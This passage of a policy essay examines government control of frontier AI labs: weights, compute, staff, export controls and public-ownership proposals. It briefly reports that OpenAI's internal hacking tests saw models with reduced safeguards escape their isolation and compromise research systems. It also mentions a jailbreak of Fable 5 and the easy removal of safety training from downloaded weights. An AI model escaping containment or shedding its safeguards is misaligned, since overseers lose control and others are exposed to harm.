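By late 2026 the two sides were fighting in the courts of both countries. Wingtech is seeking about $1.2 billion and control of Nexperia in a Dongguan court, which has frozen some of Nexperia's assets. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that in November the Dutch court told Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Nexperia's interim chief executive still thinks the halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

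The intervention partly succeeded. Nexperia's European business survived, and its revenue for 2025 fell by only about 1%. The Dutch government may also have kept technology in Europe that would otherwise have left, though nobody can know how much. But it could not make managers in Dongguan obey an order that their own government and Nexperia's owner opposed.

The United States would start from a stronger position with compute, because most of it is at home and much of the rest is in friendly countries. Its position is weaker for new chips, since the most advanced ones come mainly from factories in Taiwan. A foreign data center would also be easier for a hostile host country to keep than the Dongguan plant was, because it needs power and repairs but no regular deliveries of wafers. The host country would still have the chips even if the American owner cut off remote access and deleted its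 data.

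## Applying control to model weights and staff

A government that controlled data centers would still need a model to run in them, and the quickest way to get a good one would be to copy a lab's weights. Whether a copy would be enough depends on the government's aim.

| Aim | What it requires | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model | One copy, suitable chips, software and operators | Newer models soon overtake it |
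| Stop others from using it | Control of every copy and of everyone with access | Rival models of similar ability |
| Keep improving it | Researchers who are willing to work, or AI that can do their jobs | Researchers can resign |

In February 2026 the Pentagon mainly wanted to use Claude on its own terms. In June the Commerce Department wanted to keep foreigners from accessing two newer Claude models. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China for years would have to keep improving its models, which would take more than a copy of the current weights or a ban on foreign access.

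### Running a copied model

A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, is a 1,000-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy takes at least 13 chips, plus memory for the text the model is processing. One copy can serve only so many people at once, so a large department would need many more chips, all of a type that the lab's software supports.

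That software divides the model among the chips and schedules users' requests. Officials would want to copy it too, because writing a replacement would take time. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that any lab knows what to do with extra chips but may struggle to use methods that a rival designed around its own models.

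Training builds some safeguards into a model's weights by teaching it to refuse certain requests, while separate programs can screen what users ask and what the model answers. Officials who obtained only the weights would therefore get a model that might refuse requests they wanted it to fulfill, and they would lack filters they might need. In jhallard's imagined sequel to the Pentagon dispute, the military obtains the newest Claude without contractual limits, but the model refuses to help with automated targeting.

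This obstacle is probably smaller for a government that holds the weights. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often easily remove the safeguards from models they have downloaded. Officials could retrain their own copy in the same way, without taking the legally doubtful step of forcing the lab to do it. Some labs may also help willingly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's Pentagon contract obliges it to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

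The altered model would need testing, because retraining can change more than its refusals. The government already has some people who can do that testing. Before releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

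Operators should be easier to find than researchers. The cloud companies that already sell Claude could run the government's copy under contract, much as the Murray Company ran S. A. Woods for the Army.

Officials might still copy the wrong model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that labs keep their most advanced models inside the company, where policymakers cannot see them. An order that named only a public product could miss a stronger internal model, so the government would first need a list of every model the lab had trained.

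Even the right copy of the weights would be what jhallard calls a "depreciating asset", since newer models would overtake it within about three months. Falling behind matters little for sorting documents but a great deal for cyberwarfare, where a small advantage can decide the outcome.

### Keeping a model from everyone else

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity model. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

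The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains. It therefore shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

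The legal basis was weak. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it is unsettled whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives an export, since the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, but Anthropic had complied on the first evening, long before a court could rule.

This was an easy case of exclusion, because the company cooperated and users reached the models only through services that it could switch off. Taking a model away from the lab itself would be much harder. Officials would have to find the copies on the lab's systems, in its backups and at the cloud companies that sell the model. They would also have to watch everyone who had access, since one person with a portable drive could defeat the effort. And the researchers would still know how to train a similar model.

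### How long an exclusive lead would last

Exclusive control of one model is worth little if other people can use one that is almost as good. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and once the weights are public the developer cannot take them back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. He took Kimi's score on a benchmark index and looked back to the day when a public closed model first reached it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

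Other measures give somewhat longer gaps than Kimi's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in hacking ability, so exclusive control would last longest for one of the abilities that worry governments most.

A takeover could also shorten the lead by slowing the lab down. Suppose the lab is L days ahead, and after the takeover it works at a fraction s of its old speed while its rivals continue as before. They catch up after:

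L ÷ (1 − s) days

A lab with a 93-day lead over open-weight models would lose it in 93 days if it stopped improving, or in 186 days if it worked at half speed. The true lead may be longer, because Raschka counts only public models and labs may have stronger ones. This calculation leaves out competition among the leading closed labs, which overtake one another within weeks, according to jhallard. A government that took over one might soon find another ahead.

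American law could do little about the open-weight models already in circulation. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, and Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at certain chokepoints. Hosting services are a plausible one, since some of these models need specialized hardware that most people do not own. But a rule for American hosts would not stop a foreign government from running a model such as Kimi on its own chips.

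### Guarding the weights

Each copy of a model is another target for thieves, so a government that took a copy would increase the risk of theft, even if it was acting to reduce that risk. Any custodian would need to keep few copies, give few people access, record every use, and require approval from more than one person before anyone moves a file.

Without government help, labs may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights, according to a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued that Washington should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

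That is a good argument for helping the labs, but it does not show that the government would be a safer custodian. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could run a national AI project, drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former government hackers. It found severe weaknesses in the security and management of frontier AI that the country would have to fix whether or not it ran such a project.

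Another proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would leave the weights with the labs. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards with required safeguards for each level, like the scales they already use for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the labs, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The closest wartime equivalent is the officers Britain's Ministry of Aircraft Production posted inside the aircraft companies. With examiners in place, the government would also have people who knew a lab's systems before any emergency.

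The model can itself be a security problem. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in the company's internal hacking tests, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wants governments to impose security duties on hosting services and users as well as developers. An agency that used a copied model for hacking would face the same danger, probably with less experience of the model than its developer.

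jhallard expects strict security to slow research, because clearance rules limit who can work on a project and what colleagues can tell one another. A government that only wants to use a finished model can accept slower research more easily than one that wants to improve it.

### Whether a lab is like a foundry

Jhallard mainly argues that frontier labs, unlike steel mills, have no known recipe to follow. Labs succeed through judgment, luck with expensive training runs, and the largely unwritten knowledge of a few specialists. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind on packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had not regained a place among the leading labs.

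The essay then describes a scenario in which the government forces a lab to retrain its model. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave, teams reorganize, and investors become nervous. The government ends up with a company that has fallen behind.

This sequence is a thought experiment, so it is better evidence of what an insider fears than of what would happen. The Meta example is real, but it shows that money cannot easily create a good team, which is different from showing that government control would break one up.

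The wartime cases support part of the argument. Steel mills and railroads kept running under government control because their managers and engineers stayed. Aircraft makers are a fairer comparison with AI labs because their designs kept changing, and their record under government control is mixed. New leadership did badly at Air Associates and well at Short Brothers. New leadership can help a failing company, but a government would be most tempted to take over a lab that was doing well.

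### Researchers who can leave

The United States has never had Britain's wartime power to keep civilian workers in their jobs, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor except as punishment for a crime. Even if Congress found a lawful way to keep researchers in their jobs, it could not make them do their best work.

Lab staff also have unusually good alternatives. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and jhallard reports that many core researchers are already worth tens of millions of dollars or more. If the government took over one lab, its staff could move to another. If it took over all the labs, leaving would be harder, but staff could still retire or go abroad.

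Foreign researchers are in a weaker position, and according to jhallard they make up a meaningful share of lab staff. Many depend on work visas, so officials could favor a cooperative lab by renewing its employees' visas faster. But control over visas works better for pushing people out than for keeping them. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they had helped build them. A takeover that required security clearances could shut the same people out permanently, unless officials made exceptions.

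### How lab employees responded in 2026

Soon after the Pentagon made its demands on Anthropic, hundreds of employees at rivals Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to insist on the same two limits as Anthropic (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The number of signatures grew from about 450 to nearly 900. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

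Far fewer people resigned. Nolan names only one, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI and left over its Pentagon contract. The protests had some effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

At Google they achieved less. In 2018, several resignations and a petition with thousands of signatures had led the company to drop Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2026, about 600 employees signed a letter against a contract that allowed the military to use Google's models for "any lawful purpose", and the number of signatures later reached around a thousand. Google kept the contract. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, automation and tighter control of internal discussion had weakened them. Many of their colleagues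 did not know about the deal.

These episodes suggest that most researchers will put up with a government contract they dislike. They are weaker evidence of how researchers would react to a takeover, which would change who employs them and perhaps what they work on. Losing even a few key people can also badly harm a lab.

The employees also objected to particular uses of AI rather than to government authority in general. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow AI development (Hsiao 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Some staff who would leave a lab if the government took it over to build weapons might stay if the government took it over to make AI safer.

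### What could make them stay

Pay would keep some of the staff. Much of a researcher's pay is in company shares, so a government that took the shares, or caused their price to collapse, would have to offer something else. Jhallard thinks the most important researchers care least about money, but newer employees joined for different reasons and may have less saved.

Patriotism and a visible emergency could do more to win researchers' cooperation. A major AI-enabled attack might affect researchers as Pearl Harbor affected union leaders, who quickly gave up strikes. But the mood might not last, since many more workers went on strike in 1943. An emergency known only to officials, for example from a secret intelligence report, would persuade fewer people.

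The work itself also affects whether staff stay. Power Jets lost its engineers after the ministry stopped them from building engines, so a government that wanted to keep a lab's researchers would have to let them continue doing ambitious research. It could also give them a way to object. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AI project have a formal dissent process that must resolve complaints, with a representative to protect the complainant's identity, and that technical staff be able to trigger an emergency pause. She designed these measures for safety, but people who can stop a dangerous project from inside also have less reason to resign.

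AI may eventually make the researchers less important. It already does a growing share of the labs' research, and jhallard concedes that this could undermine the whole argument about staff. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives and largely automated research would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. Copying the weights would also become more useful, because a government with the weights and enough chips could use the model to help build its successor. The essay suggests that a patient government might wait until AI can do this.

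If a government waited, the last 50 people whose judgment the models could not replace might have more bargaining power than the 200 did. The government would also need its own experts to judge whether the automated research was any good, and most people with that skill work at the labs.

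## The dispute over public control of AI labs

The argument in 2026 over whether a government should control AI labs crossed party lines. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan to put half of each large AI company under public ownership. Three days later President Trump said government stakes in the labs would be "a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned hours earlier that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion".

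In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would gather frontier AI research into a single government project, like the Manhattan Project. A congressional advisory commission recommended a similar program that year. By December 2026 the government had not announced such a project.

### Three cases for public ownership

Sanders would collect his 50% tax in shares. Companies would owe it if their AI sales exceeded $200 million a year, according to Fortune (2026), and Newsday adds that it would also cover companies that reached the threshold later. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives the other main terms:

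- Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them, so that the public got half of the AI business.
- A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.
- A 5% annual dividend from the fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

The dividend looks optimistic. If Anthropic is worth $1.74 trillion, paying 5% on all its shares would cost $87 billion a year, more than its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. The fund could sell shares to raise the money, but then the public would lose votes. Supporters probably want the votes more than the money. The Nation (2026) calls money "a fairly small part" of the reason to take stakes, since an AI bubble could burst. But owning half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not give the public control of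 its board, so the law would have to change the company's voting rules too.

Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Sam Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the plan. OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake instead, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). That stake would give the public some of the profits but very little control.

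The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go further. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich men control, and cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Some readers took the column for a call to bail out the companies. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, because this is "a sovereignty question", and that the Defense Production Act could be the legal means of taking the companies.

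The wartime record supports Ackerman's position on compelling companies to work, but not on confiscating their property. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct a company's work but no longer allows the president to requisition its property. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes, even when the owners have defied it, as those of S. A. Woods did.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) would have the government wait to nationalize the labs until they were cheap. They argue that the labs may never make lasting profits, because models lose their value within months and competitors give similar ones away. They propose that, if investors give up on the labs, the government turn the labs' research into national laboratories and run their computing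 like a public utility. Schneier and Sanders cite civilian precedents: government research on spaceflight and nuclear power, and public supercomputing centers.

Buying a failed company avoids much of the dispute over price, but investors did not treat Anthropic as a failure when its shares began trading in November. Schneier and Sanders would also align researchers' pay with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave. If private labs were still hiring, the government might lose the researchers who made the company worth rescuing.

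### Critics of ownership

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes every version of public ownership. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that a government with a stake in AI would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. He also appeals to the history of government control over communications, and the poor telephone service under government control in 1918 partly supports this argument.

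Other critics point to shares the government already owns. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) explains that much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants the government had already promised the company. *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026) reports that the government held stakes in roughly 20 companies by June 2026 and 40 by late October. Klaassen argues that these stakes, unlike earlier bailouts, are bids for control without an exit strategy.

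Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism* says some companies made deals after official threats, such as a threat to block the foreign purchase of U.S. Steel. In that case the government got a golden share, which carries special veto rights. The Cato Institute reports that the government used the share within months, when the company planned to pause production at an Illinois plant while still paying the workers. A golden share with a veto over new models could give a government more control of an AI lab than half of its ordinary stock would.

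*Trump's Corporate Stakes Are a Gift to the Next Democratic President* (DeHaven, 2026) urges Republicans to end the experiment with government stakes in companies while they can. Progressives are already considering how to use the stakes for their own goals, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026).

FPRI (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, contrasts these holdings with the Second World War, when it says government intervention was temporary. That is true of most seized plants but not of the shares, since General Aniline & Film and Short Brothers both stayed in government hands for decades. A government that occupies a plant has to deal with its managers and workers every day, which gives it a reason to leave. Shares are much less trouble to keep. The critics are therefore right to want an exit plan, and one of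 the four tests for any government stake in Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* is that officials set the exit in advance.

### Piecemeal control and partnership

Thierer uses "soft nationalization" to mean government stakes and profit-sharing deals. Some AI governance researchers use it for a process they forecast, in which the government adds controls one at a time as its security worries grow. These controls could include reporting duties, limits on customers, and government officials inside the labs. The researchers expect the government to take full ownership only as a last resort, because it can get most of what it wants without the drawbacks of ownership.

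Events in 2026 mostly fit this forecast. The government used contracts, export controls and a nominally voluntary review of new models, but did not take over a lab. However, a forecast of gradually increasing control is hard to disprove, since almost any new rule seems to confirm it. The government might also act faster than the forecast implies if officials feared that superintelligence was close, because legal and financial obstacles that look decisive now might then matter much less.

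Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, train one frontier model as a pilot, and expand if it went well. He bases the plan on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies shared the costs and got different levels of access, although he admits that the program is notorious for delays and overruns.

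Belfield thinks a fully state-run project is very unlikely. Buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars, confiscation would meet strong legal and political opposition, and the government has little recent experience running anything similar. It would also want "active and willing" partners. The wartime record supports him on the last point. Alcoa expanded quickly once the government offered it good terms, and British officials got most of what they wanted from aircraft makers through contracts and advice.

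The partnership might not stay voluntary, though. In a later stage, chipmakers could sell their best chips preferentially, or even exclusively, to the partnership. A lab that stayed out would then be like a factory without a steel allotment in 1943. Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and he puts the allied project first on five but last on feasibility.

### Whether private companies should have this power

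The best argument for public control is about legitimacy. A company that builds very powerful AI could make decisions that affect everyone, and Belfield notes that there is little guarantee it would share the benefits. Competition also pushes it to release systems quickly, while other people bear much of the risk. If Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, a company's shareholders have no right to accept that risk for everyone else.

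This is a strong case for public authority but a weaker one for public ownership. Governments license nuclear plants and approve drugs without owning the companies, and even Thierer accepts general regulation. Supporters of ownership can reply that regulators know too little about the labs, whose most advanced models are often kept internal, but shareholders also depend on managers for information. Inspectors with a legal right to see the models would probably learn more than a commission that votes as a shareholder at annual meetings.

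The legitimacy argument also applies to the government. A president who took over a lab without a statute would have no better claim to public consent than Truman had in 1952. The argument therefore favors action by Congress, which is slow, over action by the executive.

### Whether one state project would be more dangerous

Opponents of a single national project fear that it would give the executive a powerful technology and remove the rivals that could check it. Barnett and Scher, who favor an international halt, judge in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that such a project would carry a high risk of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. They judge today's lightly regulated competition to be less dangerous in both respects but worse for misuse by criminals and terrorists, and they consider the risk of losing control of AI high in either case.

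The history of wartime labor strengthens the concern about authoritarian rule. Wartime governments needed millions of people to cooperate, and coal miners could win concessions by striking. A project whose AI did most of the research would need far fewer people, so there would be fewer who could refuse to help an official who wanted to abuse it.

But competition between labs is a weaker check than the objection implies. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within days. Competition let Anthropic refuse, but it also gave the government another supplier. Still, having separate companies helped make the dispute public. Inside a single secret project, the same disagreement might have stayed classified.

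The Manhattan Project is a warning that public control of AI labs could escape oversight. Belfield describes how officials hid the project's funding from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress. By contrast, the Truman Committee could find waste at Army camps because senators could visit them and the public could write in.

Sanders's plan would keep the labs separate but give a single seven-member commission half the shares in each of them. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* focuses on how much power the commission would have. A common owner would also have less reason to make the labs compete, which would be bad for customers but good if the main danger is a race between the labs.

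### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does, only some of which have wartime counterparts.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Closest wartime counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Tell leaders quickly about dangerous abilities | Daily reports from British aircraft makers, but on output |
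| Pause protocols | Stop development when risks pass a set level | Limitation orders, but for civilian goods |
| Board oversight | Let technical experts block a new training run | War Production Board members, but they could only advise |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have separate staff check how managers handle risk | The Truman Committee, and the economists who challenged military targets |
| Geopolitics division | Track rival states and plan for crises, including an internal power grab | Military intelligence, for rival states |
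| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey an AI agreement | None |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI systems may do in research | None |

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests handling urgent warnings by copying a US intelligence system from 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

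The board would be the strongest safeguard, because Congress would give it power to overrule the project's leaders. Roosevelt did the opposite when he put one man in charge of war production. A board that can block a training run is supposed to slow the project down, so a president who believed the country was in a race would be tempted to bypass it.

The seven safeguards do not include a date for returning the companies to their owners. American wartime laws often set such deadlines, and Congress could easily add one.

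### Whether an AI emergency resembles a war

In 1942 Americans knew who the enemy was, whereas an AI emergency could come from a hostile state, criminals, an accident or a system its developers could not control. A race with China is the closest parallel to a war, but in that race a national project could provoke China. Belfield expects governments to treat advanced AI more like climate change than like a war, as a long-term problem for which they are reluctant to borrow trillions. A major attack could quickly make them more willing to act as they would in a war.

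Many wartime powers ended with the war, but an AI emergency might have no clear end. Barnett and Scher would lift their proposed halt only when researchers were justifiably confident that they could proceed safely, which might take decades. A law that lasted "until the emergency is over" could become permanent, so Congress would need to set an expiration date and vote on any extension.

Wartime control of industry and public control of AI labs differ most in their aim. The War Production Board wanted more tanks and aircraft, which it could count. A government worried about AI might want the labs to train fewer models, or none for a while. Sanders says the public must be able to "slow it down", but his plan would also send every voter a payment that depends on the companies' success. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would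 have a reason to make sure the companies never failed. The government would have a similar reason not to slow them down.

Restraint also depends more than production does on what other countries do. Extra American tanks were useful whatever Germany did, but an American halt would achieve much less if Chinese labs continued, so Barnett and Scher want countries to build the means for a joint halt before they need it.

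The 1942 ban on car production is the best wartime example of restraining an industry, and it worked partly because carmakers had well-paid military work to replace the lost business. Labs that stopped training new models could keep selling their existing ones, but free models might catch up within months. Unless the government paid the labs for other work, they would have much more reason to resist than the carmakers did.
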